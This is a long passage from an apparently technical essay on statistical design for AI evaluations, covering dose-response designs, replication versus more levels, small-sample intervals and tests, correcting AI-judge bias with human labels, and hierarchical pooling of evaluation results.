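If the lowest and highest true means differ by D, every mean is within D/2 of the midpoint between them, so the average squared distance from the midpoint is at most D²/4. The variance is the average squared distance from the overall mean, which is never larger than the average squared distance from any other point. The variance of the true means is therefore at most D²/4, and it reaches that limit when half the copies are at each extreme.

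The noncentrality λ equals n times this variance, divided by σ², so no other placement of the twelve copies can produce a larger λ. The two-group comparison also uses only one degree of freedom for the dose and leaves ten for the noise, and none of the other F-tests has a better split. Using only the two extreme doses is therefore at least as powerful as any other design for every curve that never reverses direction.

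The size of the advantage depends on the shape of the dose-response curve. The table shows the number of units a large study needs for 80% power with six evenly spaced levels, divided by the number it needs with only the lowest and highest levels.

| True shape | Six levels, slope test | Six levels, omnibus test |
|---|---|---|
| Step in the middle | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| Step between the second and third dose | 1.6 times | 1.8 times |
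| Straight line | 2.1 times | 3.5 times |
| Plateau (each step halves the remaining gap) | 2.5 times | 3.3 times |
| Step at the last dose only | 4.2 times | 2.9 times |

A step in the middle reduces power the least because the true means are as far apart as they can be, and power is lost only because a line fits them imperfectly. With a step at the last dose, five sixths of the copies have the same expected outcome, and the line also fits badly.

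### What two extremes miss

A design that compares only the lowest and highest doses has no power beyond its 5% false-alarm rate if the outcome rises and then falls back to where it started, because both groups have the same mean. Even an incomplete fall greatly reduces power. If the rate of unwanted answers rises up to the fourth of six doses and then falls at the same pace, the rates at the lowest and highest doses differ by only a third of the rise to the peak. An omnibus test on all six doses would need fewer than half as many units as the two-dose comparison to detect the effect.

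Testing only the two extreme doses also doesn't show the shape of the relation between dose and rate. If clean copies average 12% and wholly flawed ones 30%, the rate at a dose of 20% could be anywhere from 12% to 30%, even if the rate never falls as the dose rises. An article from the Brunswik Society (2022) makes this point about studies of human judgment. The lowest and highest values can show that a relation rises, but they can't distinguish a straight line from a curve, and the middle value is the most informative for doing so.

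The proof also assumed that noise is equal at every dose. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 20 points among copies trained on wholly flawed data and 10 points at every other dose. With a straight-line relation and six copies per dose, the difference between 0% and 100% is about 2.0 standard errors, while the difference between 0% and 80% is 2.5, so the 100% dose would be a poor choice.

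If the laboratory assembles only one data set per dose, it cannot run a valid test with just the two extreme doses, but six dose levels would still leave four degrees of freedom.

Placing some replicates at a middle dose can show whether the dose response is curved. Gelman (2008) analyzed this option for a study of whether pest control reduces asthma symptoms in children. Under reasonable assumptions about the curvature, he found that omitting the middle dose is best unless the sample is very large, because a moderate sample would rarely detect the curvature.

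The twelve copies illustrate his argument. With four copies each at 0, 50 and 100%, the laboratory can compare the middle mean with the average of the other two. This difference has a standard error of 6.1 points, so the true difference would have to be about 19 points for 80% power. But if the true means rise from 12 to 30% without ever falling, the middle one can't be more than 9 points from the halfway value of 21%. Detecting even a 9-point difference with the same power would take about 45 copies. For the Emax curve of the previous section, which reaches 27.4% at the middle dose, it would take close to 90. Moving from two levels to three also reduces the information about the slope by a third.

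Gelman's argument is convincing when the only alternatives are a line and a mild curve. It is less convincing when a reversal is plausible, because the middle mean could then lie any distance from the value halfway between the means at the two extremes. One compromise is to train five copies at each extreme and two in the middle. This keeps 83% of the information about the slope and would reveal a large hump, of about 24 points or more.

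### Why regression still looked better

Cottingham and colleagues recommend regression with more than two levels, which seems to contradict the reasoning above, but their power curves hold R² fixed. As their critics pointed out, R² depends on how widely the doses are spread. With a true effect of 18 points and a standard deviation of 10 points among copies at the same dose, the regression line explains 45% of the variance if the copies are at two extremes, 27% if they are at six levels, and 21% if they are spread continuously.

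Regression's advantage therefore applies to analyzing data already collected at several doses, not to choosing the doses. A laboratory that only wants to know whether flawed data do any harm should test the two extreme doses. If it also wants to know how much flawed data it takes to cause harm, it needs to test more levels.

### Replicated regression and the lack-of-fit test

As a compromise, Cottingham and colleagues recommend replicated regression, in which several units share each dose, because it gives the researcher flexibility. The researcher can use the slope if a line fits and ANOVA if it doesn't, whereas a design with a single unit per dose doesn't allow the ANOVA.

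Replicates also make the lack-of-fit test possible. It separates two sources of the distances between the outcomes and the line. Copies at the same dose differ from each other, which is called pure error and has nothing to do with the line. The mean at each dose may also lie off the line, which is called lack of fit. With k levels and n units, the test statistic is

F = [lack-of-fit sum of squares / (k − 2)] / [pure-error sum of squares / (n − k)]

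If the line is right, both parts estimate the same noise, and F should be near 1.

Suppose four copies at each of three doses average 12, 28 and 30%, with a standard deviation of 10 points within each dose. The best-fitting straight line predicts 14.3, 23.3 and 32.3%, so the means miss it by 2.3, 4.7 and 2.3 points. Squaring these misses, adding them and multiplying by the four copies per dose gives 131, with one degree of freedom. The pure error per degree of freedom is 100, so F is 1.3, far below the threshold of 5.1. The data are therefore consistent with a straight line, even though the means look like a plateau.

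The next table compares arrangements of twelve copies. The last two columns give the straight-line effect over the full dose range that each test detects with 80% power.

| Levels × replicates | Degrees of freedom, pure error | Degrees of freedom, lack of fit | Slope test | Omnibus test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 6 | 10 | 0 | 18 points | 18 points |
| 3 × 4 | 9 | 1 | 22 points | 26 points |
| 4 × 3 | 8 | 2 | 24 points | 33 points |
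| 6 × 2 | 6 | 4 | 26 points | 47 points |
| 12 × 1 | 0 | 10 | 29 points | Impossible |

The number of dose levels determines how the ten degrees of freedom left after fitting a line are split between checking its shape and measuring the noise between replicates, called pure error. With two levels, the shape can't be checked, because a line passes through any two means. If the laboratory uses twelve levels, it has no replicates from which to estimate pure error, so it can look for curvature only by fitting a specific curve, such as one with a squared term, and trusting that it is the right one.

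The fallback deteriorates much faster than the slope test, and the lack-of-fit test is also weak. If the response stays flat up to 80% and then jumps by 42 points, the lack-of-fit test would detect the misfit in only about three in five studies. A nonsignificant result is therefore poor evidence that the relation is linear.

### Julie's six levels

Julie, the student in an example by Cottingham and colleagues, first plans twelve light levels with two mesocosms each. Her advisor asks what she will do if the relation between light and respiration isn't linear, which is likely because she expects respiration to level off in strong light. She decides that she needs at least four levels to see the shape of the relation, and that the ANOVA she would fall back on should have 80% power. Her experiments the summer before suggested that differences among replicates could make up 50 to 60% of the total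 variation. She chooses six levels with four replicates each because that variation is just low enough for this design to reach 80% power.

Julie's reasoning about the number of levels is sound, but her power estimate repeats the problem with R². The earlier experiment had only two light levels, shaded and unshaded. If noise made up 50 to 60% of the variation there, light explained 40 to 50%. With six evenly spaced levels over the same range and a straight-line relation, light would explain only about 24 to 32%. The omnibus test would then have roughly 40 to 60% power, not 80%, and its power would be similar if the response plateaued. The slope test would have 75 to 90% power if the relation were straight. She can still choose six levels, but she should not count on the fallback unless she widens the range of light.

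An evaluation team can avoid this mistake by reusing a pilot's standard deviation among units instead of its R², and recalculating λ for the new doses.

### Many levels or many replicates

Ecologists have since argued about whether to replicate at all. *To replicate, or not to replicate* (Kreyling, Schweiger and colleagues, 2018) used computer simulations and two purpose-designed experiments to compare designs by how well the fitted curve predicted the true response. It reports that designs with one unit at each of as many levels as possible always predicted best, whatever the amount of noise and whether the response was linear, humped or saturating.

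David Chalcraft objected that the simulations used a faulty measure of success, the R² between predicted and true values (*To replicate, or not to replicate – that should not be a question*, 2019). R² shows how closely the two are correlated but not whether they agree. The flaw is serious for a single straight-line relation. If the true rate rises from 12 to 30%, R² is 1 whether the fitted line rises from 20 to 21% or falls from 30 to 12%.

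Both sides, including Kreyling and Chalcraft, then worked together on a larger simulation, reported in *How to optimally allocate sampling effort in experimental ecology* (Schweiger, Garthen and colleagues, 2026). They simulated six response shapes, with 6 to 96 samples spread over 3 to 96 locations and up to 32 replicates per location, and repeated every combination 1,000 times. When they treated the shape as unknown, an algorithm chose among polynomials up to the fourth degree. They judged the fitted curves by the original R², by Chalcraft's stricter version, which requires predictions to match the true values, and by the typical size of the prediction error.

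| Effect of more replicates at the expense of levels (moderate noise) | Original R² | Chalcraft's measure | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly worse | 94% of cases | 33% | 39% |
| No significant effect | 6% | 67% | 58% |
| Significantly better | 0% | 0% | 3% |

Chalcraft was right that the original measure exaggerated the harm of replication, but replication hardly ever helped, even by his own measure. Schweiger and colleagues recommend more levels when the shape is unknown or complex, and say replication can help when the shape is simple and known. These counts support the first recommendation much more strongly than the second. The choice may also matter less than the dispute suggests, because by the two stricter measures, the number of replicates and prior knowledge of the shape together explained only 2 to 4% of the differences in accuracy.

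A comparison from analytical chemistry reaches the opposite conclusion. *Being Uncertain in Chromatographic Calibration* (Komsta, Wicha-Komsta and Kocki, 2021) used 21 measures of precision to compare ways of calibrating an instrument with 24 samples, divided among 3, 4, 6, 8 or 12 known concentrations. Three levels with eight replicates each did best, and twelve evenly spaced levels with two replicates each did worst.

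However, these measures all assume that the true relation is a line or a quadratic curve. If it is, extra levels only move samples to less informative places, so designs with few levels will score best. The assumption is reasonable in chemistry, where earlier work with the same method has usually established the shape. Komsta and colleagues recommend three levels only for routine calibration, and call six levels with four replicates the best compromise.

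Their compromise spaces the six levels unevenly, at 0, 12, 36, 64, 88 and 100%, so that they are closer together near the ends. For the twelve copies, this would give 19% more information about the slope than even spacing and lower the detectable effect from 26 to 24 points. Schweiger and colleagues found even spacing generally best for predicting a whole curve, so the uneven version suits a laboratory that mainly wants to detect an effect but also wants to see its shape.

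The results of Kreyling's and Komsta's simulations differ mostly because the simulations have different goals. Kreyling's test how well a design predicts the response at every dose when the shape of the curve is unknown, while Komsta's test how precisely it estimates the coefficients when the shape is known. Neither measures the power to detect an effect. A study of twelve units has to give up one of these aims, even with a compromise design. Schweiger, Irl and colleagues (2016), in *Optimizing sampling approaches along ecological gradients*, found that 10 to 15 locations with three replicates each predicted best in well-controlled studies, but that takes at least 30 units.

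### Optimal doses for a curve

If the laboratory assumes a particular curve, it can calculate the best doses for estimating it. The usual criterion is D-optimality, which minimizes the joint uncertainty about all the parameters. For a straight line, the D-optimal design puts half the units at each end of the dose range. For a quadratic curve, it puts a third at each end and a third in the middle.

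For the Emax curve, the third dose is no longer in the middle. The D-optimal design puts a third of the copies at zero, a third at the highest dose, and a third at the dose that produces half the effect of the highest dose. If the highest dose is 100%, this is

x = 100 × ED₅₀ / (100 + 2 × ED₅₀)

The best middle dose is 4.5% if the ED₅₀ is 5%, about 14% if it is 20%, and 31% if it is 80%. Evenly spaced doses of 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100% would put most of the copies on the flat part of the curve if the ED₅₀ were 5% or 20%.

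Designing the experiment well requires knowing ED₅₀, which is one of the things the study is supposed to find out. Komsta and colleagues call this a paradox. A wrong guess is often tolerable, though. If the laboratory assumes an ED₅₀ of 20% and the true value is 80%, its design is as precise as the optimal design would be with 14% fewer copies. If the true value is 5%, its design is as precise as the optimal design would be with 22% fewer.

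The same problem arises when the outcome is success or failure and the dose is the length of a task. To estimate both the midpoint and the steepness of a logistic curve, an evaluator should choose task lengths at which the model succeeds about 18% and 82% of the time. Those lengths depend on the model's ability, so a set of tasks that was ideal for one generation of models becomes uninformative for the next, which solves nearly all of them.

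D-optimality may also be the wrong goal. Rolka, Milliken and colleagues compared fourteen designs for experiments to find the best dose of a treatment, and found that a more D-optimal design doesn't necessarily give a more precise estimate of that dose. If the laboratory wants to know the share of flawed data at which unwanted answers exceed 15%, it should choose the design that gives the most precise estimate of that share.

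Fitting a three-parameter curve to three doses also leaves no degrees of freedom to test for lack of fit. The efficiency of a D-optimal design depends on the assumption that the curve is correct, and the design provides no way to check that assumption.

Sometimes the same units are used to estimate many curves. A laboratory might measure twenty kinds of misbehavior, each with its own ED₅₀, in the same twelve copies. *Designs for the simultaneous inference of concentration–response curves* studies this problem in a simulation of 15,233 curves. A design that was D-optimal for the whole distribution of curves gave the most precise fits. Doses evenly spaced on the original scale were also adequate, and doses evenly spaced on a log scale did worst. Log spacing puts most of the units at low doses, which helps only if most of the curves bend there. A log scale can still be right for the analysis.

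### A pilot, then placement

The standard answer to the paradox is to run the study in two stages. The laboratory first spreads a few copies over the whole range to estimate the curve roughly, then places the remaining copies where they will be most informative.

With only twelve copies and a spread of 10 points, the first stage provides little information. If it tests one copy at each of six doses, the difference between any two copies has a standard error of 14 points, almost as large as the whole effect. A pilot of this size could show that copies break down at the highest dose, or that a very strong effect has already reached its plateau at 20%, but it couldn't locate an ED₅₀. Two stages work much better when units are easy to add. For example, an evaluator who measures one model's success on tasks of different lengths can begin with thirty tasks spread over a wide range, then choose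 a hundred more near the lengths where the model starts to fail.

Conditions in the second stage also have to resemble those in the first. *Failure of Optimal Design Theory?* (2025), a toxicology case study that planned its experiments in sequence, describes the future of optimal design in practice as uncertain and recommends better control of genetic shifts in the test organisms to make such designs more consistent. In AI evaluation, a new version of the base model or the AI judge between stages would cause a similar problem. The laboratory can check for such a change by training a few clean copies in both stages.

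The doses in the second stage depend on the noise in the first, so an ordinary slope test on the pooled data may not have a false-alarm rate of exactly 5%. A simple solution is to calculate a separate p-value for each stage and combine the two by a rule fixed in advance.

### Doses that nobody can assign

Many AI studies examine existing models, so the researcher can't assign the dose. A team that wants to know whether larger models give fewer harmful answers can choose among the models that developers have released, but it can't vary their size while holding their other properties fixed.

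Suppose model size has no effect on the rate of harmful answers, but better safety training lowers that rate by 3 points per year. If models ten times as large are on average 1.5 years newer, the estimated slope will be a drop of 4.5 points for every tenfold increase in size. Testing more models doesn't remove this confounding.

The team can include the release date in the regression, but that reduces precision. If size and date have a correlation ρ among the chosen models, the variance of the slope for size becomes

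σ² / (n × Var(x) × (1 − ρ²))

A correlation of 0.9 between size and date makes the variance 5.3 times what it would be without the correlation, so a study of twelve models is about as informative as one of two or three models whose sizes and dates are unrelated. Using just the two extreme sizes instead of six evenly spaced ones adds only about 11% to the information if the relationship between date and size stays the same, though it would more than double the information if the team could assign sizes at random.

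It is more useful to look for large old models and small new ones. In a set of three small old models, three large old ones, three small new ones and three large new ones, the correlation between size and date would be near zero. This applies the two-extremes design to both variables at once. Often almost no large old models are available, because few early models were large by current standards and developers withdraw old models.

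Another option is to compare sizes within a family, which removes many confounders because developers often release several sizes together, with similar training data and methods. With twelve models, three sizes from each of four families, seven degrees of freedom remain for estimating a common slope. If the effect of size differs between families and the claim is about families in general, the family is the unit of analysis, and only three degrees of freedom remain. Some confounders can also remain, because a developer may train its small models on the outputs of its largest one or do less safety training on some sizes than on others.

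The team can adjust only for factors it can measure. Developers rarely publish what is in their training data or how they did their safety training, and these may well influence harmful answers more than size does. A study of a dozen existing models can show that larger ones behave better, but the team would need an experiment to show that size is the reason, even if it uses much smaller models that it trains itself.

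Release date is a special case because nobody expects the date itself to improve models. METR's trend summarizes the combined effect of more computing power, better methods and more data. Such a trend can be used for forecasting as long as those causes continue to change together, but confounding is a serious objection to attributing it to any one of them.

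## Outcome scores, intervals and tests at small sample sizes

So far, each copy's outcome has been its rate of unwanted answers. The laboratory could instead set a limit, such as 21%, and record only whether each copy exceeds it. Pass-or-fail results are easy to report and may match the decision at hand, but they discard information, which is already limited in a study of twelve copies.

### Graded scores and pass marks

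A limit of 21% lies halfway between the clean copies' average of 12% and the wholly flawed copies' average of 30%. With a standard deviation of 10 points, about 18% of clean copies and 82% of flawed ones exceed the limit and so fail. Fisher's exact test, the usual test for such counts, calculates how often chance alone would divide the failures between the groups at least as unevenly. With six copies in each group, a typical result is one failure against five, which gives a p-value of 0.08. Fisher's test on the failures has only about 32% power in this design, compared with 80% for a t-test on the rates themselves.

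How much information the pass mark discards depends on where it lies. Suppose a score follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a treatment shifts it by a small amount δ. The share p of units that pass then changes by φ(t) × δ/σ, where t is the distance of the pass mark from the mean in standard deviations and φ(t) is the height of the standard bell curve at that point. A pass-or-fail result has variance p(1 − p), so it keeps this share of the information in the graded score:

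φ(t)² / (p(1 − p))

| Share of units that pass | Information kept | Units needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 49% | 2.0 times |
| 10% | 34% | 2.9 times |
| 5% | 22% | 4.5 times |
| 1% | 7% | 14 times |

Scoring an outcome as pass or fail, with the pass mark at the median, loses as much information as splitting a normally distributed dose at its median. A very hard test loses far more, because few units score close enough to the pass mark for the treatment to move them across it.

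The preregistered randomized trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) had this problem. It included 153 novices, whereas earlier hands-on laboratory studies of this kind were rare and many had ten participants or fewer. The main outcome was whether a participant completed a whole laboratory workflow. Four of the 77 participants with AI help did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

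An interval suited to such small counts runs from a drop of 10 percentage points with AI help to a rise of 7, so the trial can't rule out that AI help doubled the completion rate. With a pass rate near 6%, the formula above gives a share of about 25%, so a graded score could have provided as much information as about four times as many participants. A later analysis modeled success on the separate tasks and estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This analysis used more of the data and moved the estimate toward a benefit, but its interval still includes no effect. It also deserves less weight than the main analysis because researchers added it afterwards.

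The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests AI agents on a cyber range, a simulated computer network that they have to attack in many steps. One model completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts and another in 6 of 10. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.37 for this difference. A study would need more than 40 attempts per model to detect a difference between true completion rates of 30% and 60% with 80% power.

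Counting steps can provide more information than counting completions because it also measures how far the failed attempts got. Suppose the completions are the same as before, but the range has 32 steps, and the first model's seven failed attempts ended after 9 to 20 steps while the second model's four ended after 25 to 30. If the averages over all ten attempts are 19.5 and 30.2 steps, a t-test that allows for unequal variances gives a p-value of about 0.005.

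Partial credit may measure something other than progress toward the final outcome. If an attack has twenty routine steps followed by one difficult step that decides whether it succeeds, a new model could complete many more steps without being any more dangerous. Likewise, AI help could get novices further into a laboratory procedure without helping them finish it. Partial credit is a good substitute for the final outcome only if the two improve together, which an evaluator can check in earlier data. The evaluator should also fix the weight of each step in advance, because choosing weights after seeing the data lets the evaluator influence the result.

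### Ten successes in ten attempts

Some outcomes are pass-or-fail by nature, such as whether a program runs. The textbook interval for a success rate p̂ in n independent attempts, the Wald interval, is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

If a model solves ten tasks out of ten, p̂ is 1 and the standard error is zero. The interval then runs from 100% to 100%, even though ten successes are not enough to conclude that the model never fails.

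The Wilson interval avoids this by calculating the standard error from each candidate true rate p, not from the observed one. It contains every p that lies within 1.96 of these standard errors of the observed rate. The lower limit therefore solves

1 − p = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/10)

which gives p = 10/(10 + 1.96²), or 72%.

The exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval contains the true rates that would produce ten successes in ten trials at least 2.5% of the time. The lowest such rate satisfies p¹⁰ = 0.025, so it is about 69%.

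A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each success rate is before the data come in. A uniform prior makes all rates from 0 to 100% equally plausible. With that prior, the updated distribution (the posterior) after S successes in n attempts is Beta(1 + S, 1 + n − S). After 10 successes in 10 attempts, the posterior is Beta(11, 1), and its middle 95% runs from 71.5% to 99.8%.

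| Method | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 100% to 100% | 55% to 105% |
| Wilson | 72% to 100% | 49% to 94% |
| Exact | 69% to 100% | 44% to 97% |
| Beta posterior, uniform prior | 72% to 99.8% | 48% to 94% |

The Wald interval for eight successes in ten tasks extends beyond 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, note that the interval extends below 0% or above 100% whenever the success rate or the failure rate is below 1/(1 + n/1.96²). For ten tasks this threshold is 28%, so the problem affects any result with one or two failures. A smaller problem with the Beta interval is that it excludes a rate of 100% after a perfect score, because it cuts off 2.5% of the distribution at each end. Taking the most plausible 95% of the distribution instead gives an interval from 76% to 100%.

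All four methods assume ten independent tasks, not ten attempts at one task.

### How the intervals perform in simulations

Bowyer and colleagues tested such intervals on simulated evaluations with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 100%, simulated 200 evaluations for each rate and size, and counted how often the interval contained the true rate. A 95% interval should contain it 95% of the time. The Wald interval contained it only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. The Wilson and Beta intervals were close to 95% at every size, while the exact interval was wider than necessary.

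Most of the Wald interval's shortfall in coverage at 100 questions comes from perfect and zero scores, which give an interval of zero width. If every true rate is equally likely, so is every score from 0 to n. On a ten-question test, perfect and zero scores are 2 of the 11 possible scores, so coverage can't exceed 82%. On a 100-question test, they make up 2% of evaluations. The Wald interval is therefore much less harmful when a model solves about half of 100 questions than when it solves nearly all of them.

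This setup also favors the Bayesian interval, because the true rates come from the same uniform distribution that the interval uses as its prior, which guarantees correct average coverage. When Bowyer and colleagues tried true rates that did not match the prior, the Bayesian interval's coverage was still generally at least as high as the Wald interval's.

The case for Bayesian methods is more persuasive for complicated data. When questions came in groups, neither naive nor clustered standard errors gave correct coverage in small samples, but a Bayesian model that included the groups did. Bayesian intervals also had correct coverage for the F1 score, which combines two kinds of classification error and isn't a simple average, while bootstrap intervals were too narrow.

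Arawjo ran a different set of simulations to choose the default methods for evalstats. He fixed the true pass rate at twelve values between 2% and 98%, so no prior matched them. The table shows how often each 95% interval contained the true rate.

| Interval | 15 items | 30 items | 50 items | 100 items | Worst single case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 69% | 80% | 88% | 91% | 17% |
| Bootstrap | 69% | 80% | 88% | 91% | 17% |
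| Wilson | 96% | 96% | 95% | 95% | 91% |
| Jeffreys (Bayesian) | 96% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 89% |

The bootstrap repeatedly draws new samples from the observed results and measures how much their averages vary. It doesn't assume a bell curve, so many researchers regard it as a safe choice, but it can't produce outcomes missing from the sample. If all ten results are successes, every new sample also contains ten successes, and the bootstrap interval has zero width.

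The averages in the table come from a difficult test, because seven of the twelve true rates are at most 10% or at least 90%. On results from real benchmarks, the Wald and bootstrap intervals contained the true rate about 85% of the time with 15 items and 91% with 30. Arawjo still strongly advises against using bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items. The smooth bootstrap variant kept its coverage for graded scores, but its intervals became wider than necessary as the sample grew.

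### Comparing two models on the same items

Arawjo's recommendations for 15 to 100 items depend on the type of data.

| Outcome | Interval for one average | Interval for a paired difference | Paired test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | Wilson | Bonett–Price | McNemar mid-p |
| Continuous score with limits | t-interval on a log-odds scale | t-interval on a log-odds scale | Wilcoxon signed-rank |
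| Rating from 1 to 5 | t-interval on a log-odds scale | Bayesian, normal–inverse-gamma | Wilcoxon signed-rank |

McNemar's test uses only the items on which two models disagree. Suppose models A and B attempt the same twenty tasks. A solves six that B fails, B solves one that A fails, and they agree on the other thirteen. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be a coin toss. A split of six to one or more uneven, in either direction, occurs in 16 of the 128 equally likely outcomes, so the exact p-value is 0.125. The exact test is somewhat too cautious here because p-values can take only a few values in such a small sample. The mid-p version counts the observed split at half weight and gives 0.07.

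The Bonett–Price interval adds one imaginary disagreement in each direction before it applies the normal approximation. The adjusted shares are 7/22 and 2/22, which gives a difference of 23 percentage points and an interval from −2 to 48. The data favor A, but neither the interval nor the test rules out a tie.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval for this kind of comparison, but Arawjo prefers Bonett–Price because it has better worst-case coverage (92% against 89%) and fewer false alarms. The Bayesian interval detected real differences slightly more often (in 24% of simulated comparisons against 20%). Either is a reasonable choice, and they differ from each other much less than they both differ from the bootstrap.

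Ordinary tests for graded scores were more reliable than the intervals for pass rates. With 20 items, the paired t-test had a false-alarm rate of 4.9% on continuous scores, many of them strongly skewed. This is reassuring for a laboratory that compares the average rates of its copies with a t-test, although the simulations of tests didn't include fewer than 20 items. The Wilcoxon test, which uses ranks, has the same limits as other permutation tests, so with five pairs its smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.06.

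Arawjo describes the 15-item minimum in evalstats as loosely informed by the simulations. Around that size, it is hardest for a test to control false positives without losing power. The minimum isn't a mathematical limit. A Wilson interval for ten items is still valid, but it may be too wide to help anyone decide.

### Scores from an AI judge

The calculations so far assume that the recorded outcomes are correct. In many evaluations an AI judge grades the answers, and researchers justify this by showing that the judge agrees well with human raters on a sample. Arawjo found that using an AI judge can lead to many false positives even when the agreement is high.

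A judge's bias distorts a comparison when it differs between the groups. Suppose two models are equally good, but one writes longer answers, and the judge's bias toward length raises that model's scores by 0.1 standard deviations. With 1,000 answers per model, the standard error of the difference is √(2/1,000), or 0.045 standard deviations, so a test on the judge's scores would give a significant difference in about 61% of studies. A shift of 0.1 standard deviations hardly affects the judge's agreement with humans.

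Agreement doesn't show whether a judge is biased, and higher agreement can even raise the false-alarm rate. Random errors in a biased judge's scores lower agreement, but they also add noise that makes a test less likely to mistake a small bias for a real difference. In Arawjo's simulations with ratings from 1 to 5, the false-alarm rate was highest when agreement was between about 0.8 and 0.9, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and returned to 5% only above 0.99. For pass-or-fail grades, higher agreement did reduce false alarms, but the rate was still about 37% in some simulations with an agreement of 0.81. These rates depend on the biases Arawjo simulated, and with an unbiased judge the rate stayed at 5%.

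He also gives a real example with 860 student essays on four topics. Trained human raters had scored the topics almost equally (p = 0.47). The average score of six AI judges agreed with the human ratings at 0.66, a level conventionally called "substantial", but the judges' scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002). The judges had overrated one topic by 0.15 points on a five-point scale and underrated another by 0.06.

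### Correcting the judge with human labels

Prediction-powered inference, the correction that evalstats uses, estimates the judge's bias from a random sample of answers that humans also grade:

corrected rate = judge's rate on all other answers + average of (human grade − judge's grade) on the labeled answers

Suppose the judge marks 30% of 1,000 answers as unwanted. Humans and the judge then both grade another 50 answers, chosen at random. The judge marks 16 of these as unwanted and the humans mark 13. They disagree on five answers, four that only the judge marks and one that only the humans mark. The average difference, human minus judge, is −3/50, or −6 percentage points, so the corrected rate is 30% − 6 points = 24%.

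The standard error has to include the uncertainty of the correction. The judge's rate on the 1,000 answers contributes a variance of 0.3 × 0.7/1,000, or 0.0002, and the average difference on the 50 labeled answers contributes about 0.0019. The standard error is the square root of the sum, about 4.6 points. The human grades alone would give 6.2 points, so including the judge's grades makes the estimate more precise. But a laboratory that trusted the judge completely would report a standard error of only 1.4 points, around an estimate that is probably too high.

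The method can also give the judge less weight when its grades are less informative. With the best weight, the data are worth about

n_labeled / (1 − ρ² × (1 − n_labeled/N))

human labels, where N is the total number of answers and ρ is the correlation between the judge's grades and the human ones. In the example, ρ² is about 0.59, so 50 human labels plus the judge are worth about 113 labels. With 30 labels, 300 answers and a ρ² of 0.4, the gain is only 17 labels. Arawjo considers a judge worthwhile above a ρ² of about 0.4 and not worth the trouble below 0.2.

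He recommends at least 30 human labels per condition. The labeled answers must be a random sample, and nobody may use them to improve the judge's instructions, because the judge would then make fewer mistakes on them than on the rest. The correction also assumes that the human grades are right, so it is unreliable if raters can't agree on what counts as an unwanted answer.

In the running example, the copies remain the units. The laboratory could have humans grade 30 of the 100 answers from each copy, correct each copy's rate and run the usual t-test on the twelve corrected rates. This would raise the standard error for six copies against six from 5.8 to about 6.3 points if the judge is like the one above and is given the best weight. The increase is small compared with the benefit of removing a bias that might depend on the dose, though the laboratory would have to pay for 360 human labels.

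### Partial pooling

A laboratory often measures several related quantities with few data points for each. It can analyze each one separately, which gives noisy estimates, or average everything, which hides real differences. Hierarchical models use a compromise called partial pooling. They treat the true values as draws from a common distribution and estimate its mean and spread from the data.

Suppose a model attempts five kinds of task ten times each and succeeds in 20, 40, 50, 60 and 80% of attempts. The average is 50%, and the variance of the five rates is 500 squared percentage points. Chance variation in ten attempts accounts for about 210 of this, which leaves 290 for true differences between the kinds of task. Each estimate then moves toward the average and keeps only this share of its distance from it:

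w = 290 / (290 + 210) = 0.58

| Observed rate | 20% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partially pooled estimate | 33% | 44% | 50% | 56% | 67% |

The extreme rates change most because they are probably extreme partly by chance. If the laboratory ran 100 attempts per kind of task and observed the same rates, the chance variance would be 21 and w would be 0.96, so the estimates would hardly change.

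*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework and software from the UK AI Security Institute for fitting Bayesian models of this kind to evaluation results. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions, and its estimated accuracy was 47% for coding and 84% for reasoning. The plain average over all questions is about 78% because most of them test reasoning, while the hierarchical estimate of overall performance lies midway between the two domains. Both figures are valid because they measure different things. Averaging the two domain scores would also have given a midpoint.

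One example with little data comes from GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents. Four language models attempted each task about ten times per setting. On most tasks they either always succeeded or always failed, so a statistical model that gave each task its own success probability fitted much better than one that didn't. More reasoning effort helped o3-mini at every level of difficulty and helped o1 on all but the hard tasks.

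*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, applies a related method to 22 language models on three benchmarks. It distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the test's own questions, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on all questions of that kind. These correspond to the first two rows of the earlier table of claims. The usual standard error is valid for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy, because it includes the chance variation in which questions are on the test.

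NIST's *New Report* summarizes the work and gives results for GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Some pairs of language models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Averaging repeated answers narrowed the intervals for generalized accuracy, and the mixed model narrowed them further while giving similar estimates. The mixed model's added precision depends on further assumptions about how a language model's ability and a question's difficulty produce correct answers. Evaluators can check some of these assumptions.

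The mixed model also separates variation between questions from variation across repeats of the same question. The tested models scored about 83% on average on two sets of BIG-Bench Hard questions, one about simple tables and one about logical fallacies. They were more consistent across repeats of a table question than of a fallacy question, but their scores varied more between table questions. Repeating each question more times would therefore help more with the fallacies, and adding questions would help more with the tables.

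### How many data points are enough

Luettgau and colleagues claim that their approach gives stable estimates with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation, while evalstats does not report results for fewer than 15. Arawjo reports that Keller and colleagues also caution that very small benchmarks limit the usefulness of any frequentist method (one without priors).

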